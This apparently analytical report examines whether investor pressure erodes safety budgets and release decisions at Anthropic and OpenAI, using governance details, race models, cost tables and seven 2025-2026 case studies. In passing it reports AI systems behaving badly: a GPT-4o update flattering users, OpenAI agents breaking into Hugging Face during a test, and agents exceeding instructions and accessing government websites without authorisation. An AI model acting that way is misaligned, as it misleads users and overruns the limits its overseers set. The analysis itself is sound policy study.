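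The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors, so it could in principle install a board that insisted on a larger safety budget. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but for most decisions it would have to act through those directors. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust more a good-governance body than a safety body.

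The co-founders control 50.1% of general votes, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them overrule the trust if the employees agree. Both groups own a lot of stock, so they have a personal interest in the share price. The co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock weakens that interest, although the charities they support will get more if the price rises.

Outside shareholders who think Anthropic is breaking the trust's terms can sue only with 10% of a defined class of voting shares, held for at least a year and throughout the lawsuit, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. That could mean owning around $100bn of stock.

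Investors won't gain much control when the founders leave, either. The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board then splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so hostile shareholders would need several years to replace the directors they can vote on.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has stronger powers on paper. It owns 26% of the company and appoints and removes every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a release. But Altman or a delegate makes the initial decision, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". At the $1.25tn valuation OpenAI is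 seeking, the foundation's stake would be worth $325bn. One way to reduce this conflict of interest is to keep some foundation directors off the company's board, as with the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who sits only on the foundation's.

These powers also depend on an agreement that OpenAI made with state attorneys general in October 2025. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expects OpenAI to ask for changes if the structure makes a listing difficult.

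A board can replace a chief executive who neglects safety, but only if it notices the neglect. None of the powers described here sets a minimum safety budget, and part-time directors would find gradual cuts to safety researchers' compute much harder to notice than a dangerous release.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers that profit would not always come first and asked them not to think of the purchase "in purely transactional terms" (quoted by Dina). It also warned that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

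Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic presents safety as good for business. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company called capability and safety "mutually reinforcing". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes its warning that models might improve too quickly for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would pay for safety.

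Companies' statements about their risks and strengths reveal little about their safety budgets. Companies list risks partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something, and they describe their strengths to sell shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to everyone else.

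Investors had fair warning about Anthropic's duty to the public before they bought. Axios had suggested in June that the duty might lead some of them to discount the shares. The listing priced above its range, so Anthropic could afford any discount, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without that duty.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of why labs might cut safety even if everyone involved would prefer they didn't. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because safety slows it down. The team with the highest score builds transformative AI, and avoids disaster with probability s.

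Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much it minds losing. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back only as long as:

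> s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader picks the highest level of safety that keeps the follower from overtaking. That level is the lead, Δ, divided by e, capped at 1. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

In this model, the effect of extra capital depends on who gets it. The chance of disaster rises to 80% if investors help the follower halve the gap, and falls to 20% if they help the leader double it. Investors who own parts of several labs should also mind less which one wins, which lowers e and increases safety. Google, for example, has its own lab and a stake in Anthropic. But Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so the investors with some of the weakest reasons to race have little say in its decisions.

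### Two firms and a $100bn market

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $100bn. If they are equally careful, each has a 50% chance of winning it. A firm that cuts safety while its rival doesn't has an 80% chance. Each firm that cuts safety also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that makes the market worthless for both. The table gives each firm's expected winnings.

| | B keeps safety | B cuts safety |
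|---|---|---|
| A keeps safety | A $50bn, B $50bn | A $18bn, B $72bn |
| A cuts safety | A $72bn, B $18bn | A $40bn, B $40bn |

A gains $22bn by cutting safety spending, whether or not B cuts too. If B is careful, for example, cutting raises A's payoff from $50bn to $72bn (0.9 × $80bn). The same is true for B, so both firms cut and end up with $40bn each instead of $50bn, even if neither is reckless or doubts the danger.

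Liability can change this result. If the firm responsible for a disaster has to pay damages, cutting safety spending costs it 10% of those damages on average, so damages above $220bn would outweigh the $22bn gain. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, and one with only $100bn would still gain $12bn on average. Insurance doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

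A shared standard works if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds $22bn. If auditors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be more than $44bn. A standard has an advantage over liability because regulators can collect the fine before a disaster, while the firm still has money.

Customers can also punish a careless firm. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this by giving unsafe developers some chance of being exposed, after which nobody adopts their products. In the two-firm example, suppose an exposed firm's customers switch to its rival if the rival is still in business. Once the chance of exposure passes about 31%, each firm does better by staying careful, whatever the other does.

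That assumes customers care about the same safety failures as the public. A bank will stop buying from a lab whose model leaks account details. The bank has less reason to pay extra for research into whether much more powerful models might escape human control, since any harm would fall mostly on other people.

### Does more danger stop the race?

In the two-firm example, a larger potential catastrophe makes firms more careful because each firm's own choice adds to the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if a firm expects the same catastrophe whichever competitor wins the race, the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision, because its own restraint would prevent nothing. How far labs race therefore depends on whether each believes its own caution reduces the risk.

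*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is in a competitor's interest. It argues that the prize may be smaller than it looks and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The effect on opponents is the more important point, because in the two-firm example a prize of any size gives both firms a reason to cut safety spending. Firms that compete repeatedly can reward each other's restraint, which is impossible in a one-off game.

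Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs that each spend half their compute on making models more capable and 5% on safety. The labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance would fall to 53.6% if every lab raised its safety share to 25%, and to 4.1% if a common rule slowed all three labs so that the same transition took 69 months.

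Larger safety budgets achieve so little in Gan's model because it assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. Five times as much compute therefore speeds up learning by only about 60%, and more time helps far more. The 75% is also an input. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race as fast as they do in that scenario. The model is useful for comparing policies but can't show how dangerous the race is.

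In the model, adding labs makes each one race harder, so capital that launches a new competitor can increase the pressure on all the others. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't slow the race in the model, because it includes safety audits but no penalties or limits on speed.

### A pledge of 20%, and little else to measure

OpenAI made the clearest public promise about a safety budget. In July 2023 it pledged to spend, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured to date on a new Superalignment team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people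 familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute.

*Strategic Preemption* cites the 2024 resignations as evidence that labs trade safety for speed. The resignations are good evidence that the team involved lost an internal contest for compute, but weaker evidence that investors caused the loss, because researchers who wanted to build better models were competing for the same chips.

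The pledge also covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the amount promised would not grow as OpenAI acquired more. If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, 20% of its current compute is 5% of its total a year later and 1.25% the year after that. A lab could therefore have kept such a pledge while the share of its compute used for safety fell sharply.

Comparable figures for other labs are scarce. Gan's 5% figure is an assumption, and outsiders have no audited data over time on what share of any leading lab's staff or compute goes to safety.

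In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek a D. The index mostly assesses policies, test results and openness rather than spending, so a lab can improve its grade by publishing more without hiring more safety researchers.

### How much would be enough?

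*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) offers a benchmark for society as a whole, based on what people already pay to avoid dying. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10m, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, slightly more than a year of US GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about $5,000 a year, or over 5% of income.

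This simple sum assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, the sum would justify spending about 0.5% of income. Jones therefore models uncertainty about the size of the risk and about how well spending reduces it, and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even with no weight on future generations. One percent of US GDP is about $315bn a year, or roughly 40% of what the five hyperscalers are spending on capex in 2026.

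By the same reasoning, a lab would choose to spend less on safety than society would want. At Anthropic's listing price, removing a 1% chance of losing everything would be worth about $15bn to its shareholders. Removing a 1% chance of death for 340 million Americans is worth about $34tn, more than 2,000 times as much. But even purely selfish shareholders should support a sizeable safety budget if they believe the risk is real and that their own lab can reduce it, since $15bn is nearly a quarter of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

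### The case that investors' money helps

Investment also funds safety research. Studying how the most capable models deceive or resist control requires access to those models and a lot of compute. If a lab's budget grows from $10bn to $50bn while safety's share falls from 10% to 5%, safety funding still rises from $1bn to $2.5bn. Whether people are safer depends on whether the danger grew faster than safety funding.

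Business customers add to the demand for safety. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts them by emphasising safety. Companies that let AI agents handle their money or code have good reason to pay for models that follow instructions. Some of the research that makes a model reliable also makes it easier to control.

Labs that are short of money might cut safety spending more. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a risk that fell on the participant who made them. The experiment and its accompanying model linked unsafe choices to appetite for risk, early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. A lab that can't afford next year's chips has more reason to fear falling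 behind than one that has just raised $117bn. However, volunteers in a game don't have boards or customers, and labs, unlike the participants, can pass much of their risk on to others.

This is a persuasive argument against depriving labs of money, but a weaker one for expecting safety budgets to keep up, because new capital also brings larger compute bills, more shareholders and better-funded rivals. Anthropic's listing eased its need for cash only for a while.

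### Why a correlation wouldn't settle it

Anthropic's risk-management score from SaferAI, an independent rating organisation, fell from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter, connects this decline, and a weaker safety policy in February 2026, to Anthropic's rising valuation. Funding rose as safety effort fell, but SaferAI first lowered the score because Anthropic had replaced numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, which does not show how many researchers it employed.

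But Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend heavily on investors, got better grades in the AI Safety Index than Meta, which has a large advertising business. Founders' beliefs could explain this difference between labs, since people worried about AI risk started Anthropic. Better models could explain the trend over time, because they attract investors and also make old safety thresholds harder to apply. Safety could also affect funding, if a reputation for it wins customers and then capital.

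A better test would use a change in funding unrelated to a lab's safety or its models, much as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used money flowing into buyout funds to study start-ups. A general fall in share prices might work. Suppose that before the fall, safety work had followed similar trends at labs that would soon need new money and at labs with plenty of cash. If the labs that needed money then cut safety work by more, financial pressure would be the likely cause. There are only a handful of leading labs, so one unusual chief executive could still distort the result.

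That test requires data, and the most useful disclosure would be the compute and staff time each lab gives to safety every quarter, under a fixed definition that an auditor can check. It should separate work that makes current products more reliable from research on controlling future models, because investors have a reason to fund the first, and labs that reported only a combined figure could hide cuts to the second. Labs could also report how much compute their safety teams requested and received, which would have exposed OpenAI's shortfall within months. Disclosing executives' bonus targets would show whether any of them lose money by protecting the safety budget.

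Chakravorti proposes a second prospectus covering risks to the public, and these figures would fit in it. Anthropic already has to publish accounts every quarter, so it could add them with little extra work. OpenAI could publish them before it goes public.

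## Whether financial pressure changes release decisions

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The delay was intended to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that it had similarly stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

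Both companies were raising money that autumn, and investors usually want faster growth. In September, Amodei had warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". Some earlier decisions, especially at OpenAI in 2025, look like examples of such a race.

### What a delay costs and what a bad release costs

A lab that holds back a finished model loses extra sales. Those sales are worth most in the first few months, before rivals catch up and prices fall. The lab still pays for the compute it reserved for the model's customers, so it saves almost nothing by selling less, though it can use some of the idle chips for research. Some customers may switch to a rival with a better model and not come back.

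A bad release can cost far more. Injured people may sue, a regulator may order the lab to withdraw the model, and customers may stop trusting the company. A lab can incur some of these costs before it releases anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. California sued OpenAI in November, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, alleging that the company should have foreseen the attack.

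The lab in the example below earns $68bn a year, matching Anthropic's pace in the third quarter. It spends 55% of that on compute, the same share as Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The other figures are assumptions.

| Six-week delay | $bn | Bad release | $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales, if the model would have raised revenue by 20% | 1.57 | Three months without any sales | 17.0 |
| 2% of customers leave for a year | 1.36 | 10% of customers leave for two years | 13.6 |
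| Half of the idle compute goes to other uses | −0.43 | Damages and fines | 20.0 |
| Total | 2.50 | Total | 50.6 |

Waiting pays if it makes a bad release sufficiently less likely:

> fall in the chance of a bad release × $50.6bn > $2.5bn

The break-even point is 4.9 percentage points. If an immediate release has a 10% chance of going badly and six weeks of work would cut that to 4%, the lab should wait. If the work would cut it only to 6%, the lab does better to release. Other assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

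| Change to the example | Break-even fall in the chance of a bad release |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9 points |
| The new model would have raised revenue by 50% | 8.3 points |
| 10% of customers leave for a year because a rival launches first | 15.7 points |
| The lab is about to sell $50bn of shares, and the delay lowers their price by 10% | 15.9 points |
| The lab also counts $500bn of harm to other people | 0.5 points |

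Investors affect release decisions most directly through the share sale. After a 10% fall, the lab has to hand over shares that would previously have fetched $55.6bn, so its existing owners lose $5.6bn. A lab that has just raised its money avoids this loss. The last row is the most worrying because a lab that ignores harm to others will release models that society would want it to hold back.

Short delays are cheap by comparison. One more week of testing costs this lab about $0.2bn if no customers leave, and is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of a bad release by at least 0.4 percentage points.

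### Seven decisions

| Date and lab | Decision | Stated reason | Financial position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, OpenAI | Gave some safety testers only days | Faster, more automated tests | Had just agreed a $40bn round | Released the model, o3, that month |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users | Good test results and user ratings | Same | Began withdrawing it three days later |
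| April 2026, Anthropic | Limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations | The model's hacking ability | Raised $30bn in February | Revenue kept growing fast |
| June 2026, Anthropic | Released Fable 5, a similar model, to everyone | New safeguards | Had filed for a listing eight days earlier | Later versions still on sale in the autumn |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and a new model's hacking ability | Expected years of deficits | Kept its largest planned run on hold |
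| September 2026, OpenAI | Paused frontier training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Agents exceeding their instructions | Seeking another $30bn | Resumed training on 1 October, and had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market by November |
| November 2026, Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety | Had just raised $117.6bn | Shares rose, and training is due to start in January |

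### Shorter tests and a flattering chatbot

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 two years earlier. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI said it had automated many of the tests. That is plausible, but automation doesn't give outside testers more time to look for problems nobody has thought of.

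Lost sales alone would hardly justify the rush. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10bn a year by that June, so on the assumptions above an extra week would have cost it roughly $30m. The company was also not short of cash, having just agreed what was then the largest private funding round ever. Fear that a rival would launch first explains the rush better. The new money may have added to the pressure, since investors who value a lab at $300bn expect it to stay ahead.

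On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began praising users' bad ideas and encouraging their doubts and anger. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but it released the update because automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. OpenAI had also started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

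The release could go wrong without anyone skipping a test because OpenAI gave more weight to what customers liked, which is close to what makes money, than to its own experts' unease. Once the problem became public, OpenAI fixed it within days by restoring the previous version. If a model helped someone build a weapon, the harm would be much harder to reverse.

### Release rules that depend on rivals

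OpenAI also revised its release rules that April. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model whose dangerous capabilities are rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model rated "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. Executives can reject the internal safety group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

The revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added a clause that lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm what the other developer did, announce that it is lowering its requirements, judge that doing so adds no meaningful risk overall, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

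A reasonable argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's models prevent little harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's. But if every lab adopted the same rule, the least careful lab would set the standard for the rest. The clause also leaves OpenAI to judge the extra risk while it is losing customers to the less careful product.

Anthropic's safety policy now also depends on what its competitors do. A critical forum post, *Anthropic has solved alignment*, describes how the company released its policy's "brake" after other labs failed to make similar commitments. The third version of the policy still requires Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", according to a passage quoted in a fictional scenario, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*. That duty ends when the company has a strong argument that it has contained the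 catastrophic risk, or when it no longer has a lead over competitors.

This rule closely resembles the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy could require a delay of a few months at most. Investors who fund a rival shorten the lead, which also shortens the longest delay Anthropic has promised.

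OpenAI's 2026 documents mostly add checks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet Californian and European law, covers released models but applies to models in internal use only in some cases. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test, showed that this left a gap. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023.

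In September OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". By November OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

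Outsiders can enforce little of this. California can fine a lab up to $1m for breaking the lab's own published framework. The maximum fine is about half a percent of what a week's delay costs in the example above.

### Anthropic restricts one model and releases another

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's June review supports Anthropic's explanation for limiting the release. It found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorised group gained access to the model through a contractor's account on the day of the announcement.

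A shortage of compute could also explain the decision. Anthropic didn't have enough chips for its customers in 2026, and a large new model would have required more of them. Fable 5 came out in June, after Anthropic had agreed to rent chips from SpaceX. But Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic wouldn't have needed those safeguards if chips had been the only problem.

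The restriction was also good publicity, because a model considered too dangerous to sell sounds very capable. Helping companies secure their software was useful to Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. The commercial cost was apparently small, because annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May even though Anthropic's best model was not on general sale from April. Investors had little reason to complain, although Anthropic might have grown even faster if it had sold the model.

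Anthropic's planned listing makes its June release look more commercially motivated. The company filed its confidential draft on 1 June and made the release on 9 June. On 4 June it published a report on AI that builds AI, in which it offered to pause only if competitors verifiably did the same. According to a summary from Fudan University, the reason was that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less. This argument about races is sound, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares.

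Governments can override a lab's release decisions. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, mentions in passing that the US government had Fable 5 pulled in June. If so, political rather than financial pressure limited the release. Vonk was using the next version, Fable 5.1, by September.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's August pause followed a real incident, which makes safety a more credible explanation for it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It had also concluded on 7 August that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

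OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring system needed extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it monitored, or $2bn for every $10bn spent on that inference. This added expense makes it unlikely that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse to save chips. Protecting itself from lawsuits and regulators is a more credible second motive, and it favored the same course of action as safety did.

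On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The Otago Daily Times described the decision more strongly in its headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

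The timing supports a political explanation. AI executives were meeting President Trump the next day, and a company that had just held back a model would arrive with some credibility. But OpenAI's annual developer conference, where Altman was giving the keynote, was also the next day. That would have been an ideal occasion to launch a model, so the company gave up valuable publicity.

OpenAI was also negotiating to raise $30bn at about that time. Fundraising can push a lab towards release, but it can also give it a reason to hold back, because investors buying in at a valuation of over $1tn have a lot to lose from another break-in. By November OpenAI could tell such investors that frontier training ran without live internet access and that a central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It had also concluded that isolating models was not enough on its own, as reported in EconoTimes'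 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Anthropic's delay after listing

Amodei said that no incident had caused the November delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were joining them from the teams that build models.

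Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested other explanations for the pause. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. The company had released Fable 5.2 that month, so a gap between large runs would not be surprising. Another commenter noted that the new US Congress would take office at about the time the pause ended.

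Anthropic was also short of compute. Postponing a large run would free some chips for paying customers, but only a little if such runs use about as small a share of compute as at other labs. The company also faced pressure over its reputation. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it was not a safe lab.

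The staff transfers are the best evidence that the delay was more than publicity. The company loses nothing from an idle gap between training runs, but moving over 100 people, including senior leaders, off model building will slow it until they return. No outsider has published a count of these moves, although the evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check them.

Self-interest can also favor slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help the leader keep its lead, but a delay by Anthropic alone shrinks that lead. The charge of self-interest is therefore much stronger against the September proposal than against the November decision.

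### What share prices did

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November. By early afternoon they were up 11.4% at $102.32, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). They closed at $106.45, about 16% above the previous close, which added roughly $260bn to the company's value.

The delay itself can't account for a change of that size. In the break-even example, holding back a finished model for six weeks costs $2.5bn, about 0.15% of Anthropic's market value that morning. Its shares often moved much further than that without any such news. *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they had fallen as much as 12% on their second day of trading.

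The share price may have risen for other reasons. Nolan reports rumours over the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and investors may have taken them as a sign of a much more powerful model. They may also have liked Amodei's proposed regulations, which a rich company could afford to comply with more easily than a new competitor. The rise shows that a listed lab can announce a short delay without its share price collapsing, but it doesn't show that investors reward caution.

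Investors reacted differently to calls for an industry-wide slowdown. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) reported that AI shares fell on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay. The difference makes sense because an agreement among all the labs could reduce orders for chips and data centres, while Anthropic has to pay for its compute whether or not it delays a model. Investors may therefore tolerate one lab's pause but resist a coordinated slowdown, which would do more for safety.

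### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is only two to three days mainly because Anthropic delayed one large training run, not its research. Its researchers can use the time and chips for experiments, and apply what they learn once the run begins. For the same reason, Anthropic loses little by delaying. The delay also gives it six weeks to improve its alignment methods and its protections against theft of the next model's weights before that model exists. The estimate doesn't measure this benefit.

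Amodei also announced a less conspicuous experiment that could matter more, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

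A waiting period has a larger effect than a single pause because it slows every generation of models. Its effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Like Lifland, Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

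### How far the cases can be trusted

Across the seven release decisions, labs were not consistently hastier when they needed money more. OpenAI cut testing time just after securing $40bn and held back a model while seeking $30bn more. Anthropic's delay came when it had more cash than ever, which fits the idea that money makes restraint easier, but that is one case. None of the seven decisions involved a lab close to running out of money, when the pressure to release would be greatest.

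The sample is also biased. Labs announce pauses themselves and explain them in flattering terms, while the public hears about rushed tests only when somebody leaks them or a product fails, so counting the four cautious decisions in the table against the other three would prove nothing. Labs can present almost any choice as responsible. Anthropic could say it restricted Mythos Preview to protect the public and released Fable 5 to stay at the frontier, where it could influence other labs.

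Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but gives no total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. The seven cases fit Mowshowitz's description. They are good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't rule out delays of a few weeks, even around a listing or a funding round. But in none of them did a lab keep a finished model off the market for many months while competitors sold similar ones. Mythos Preview's successor was on general sale after about two months, and GPT-6.1 Astra's after even less.

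Anthropic's pause on general releases could become such an example, because it has no end date. The pause does little commercial harm while Fable 5.2 is new. If competitors overtake that model in 2027 and the filters still aren't good enough, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping its promise and keeping its customers, in a year when its compute bill is set to exceed its current revenue.
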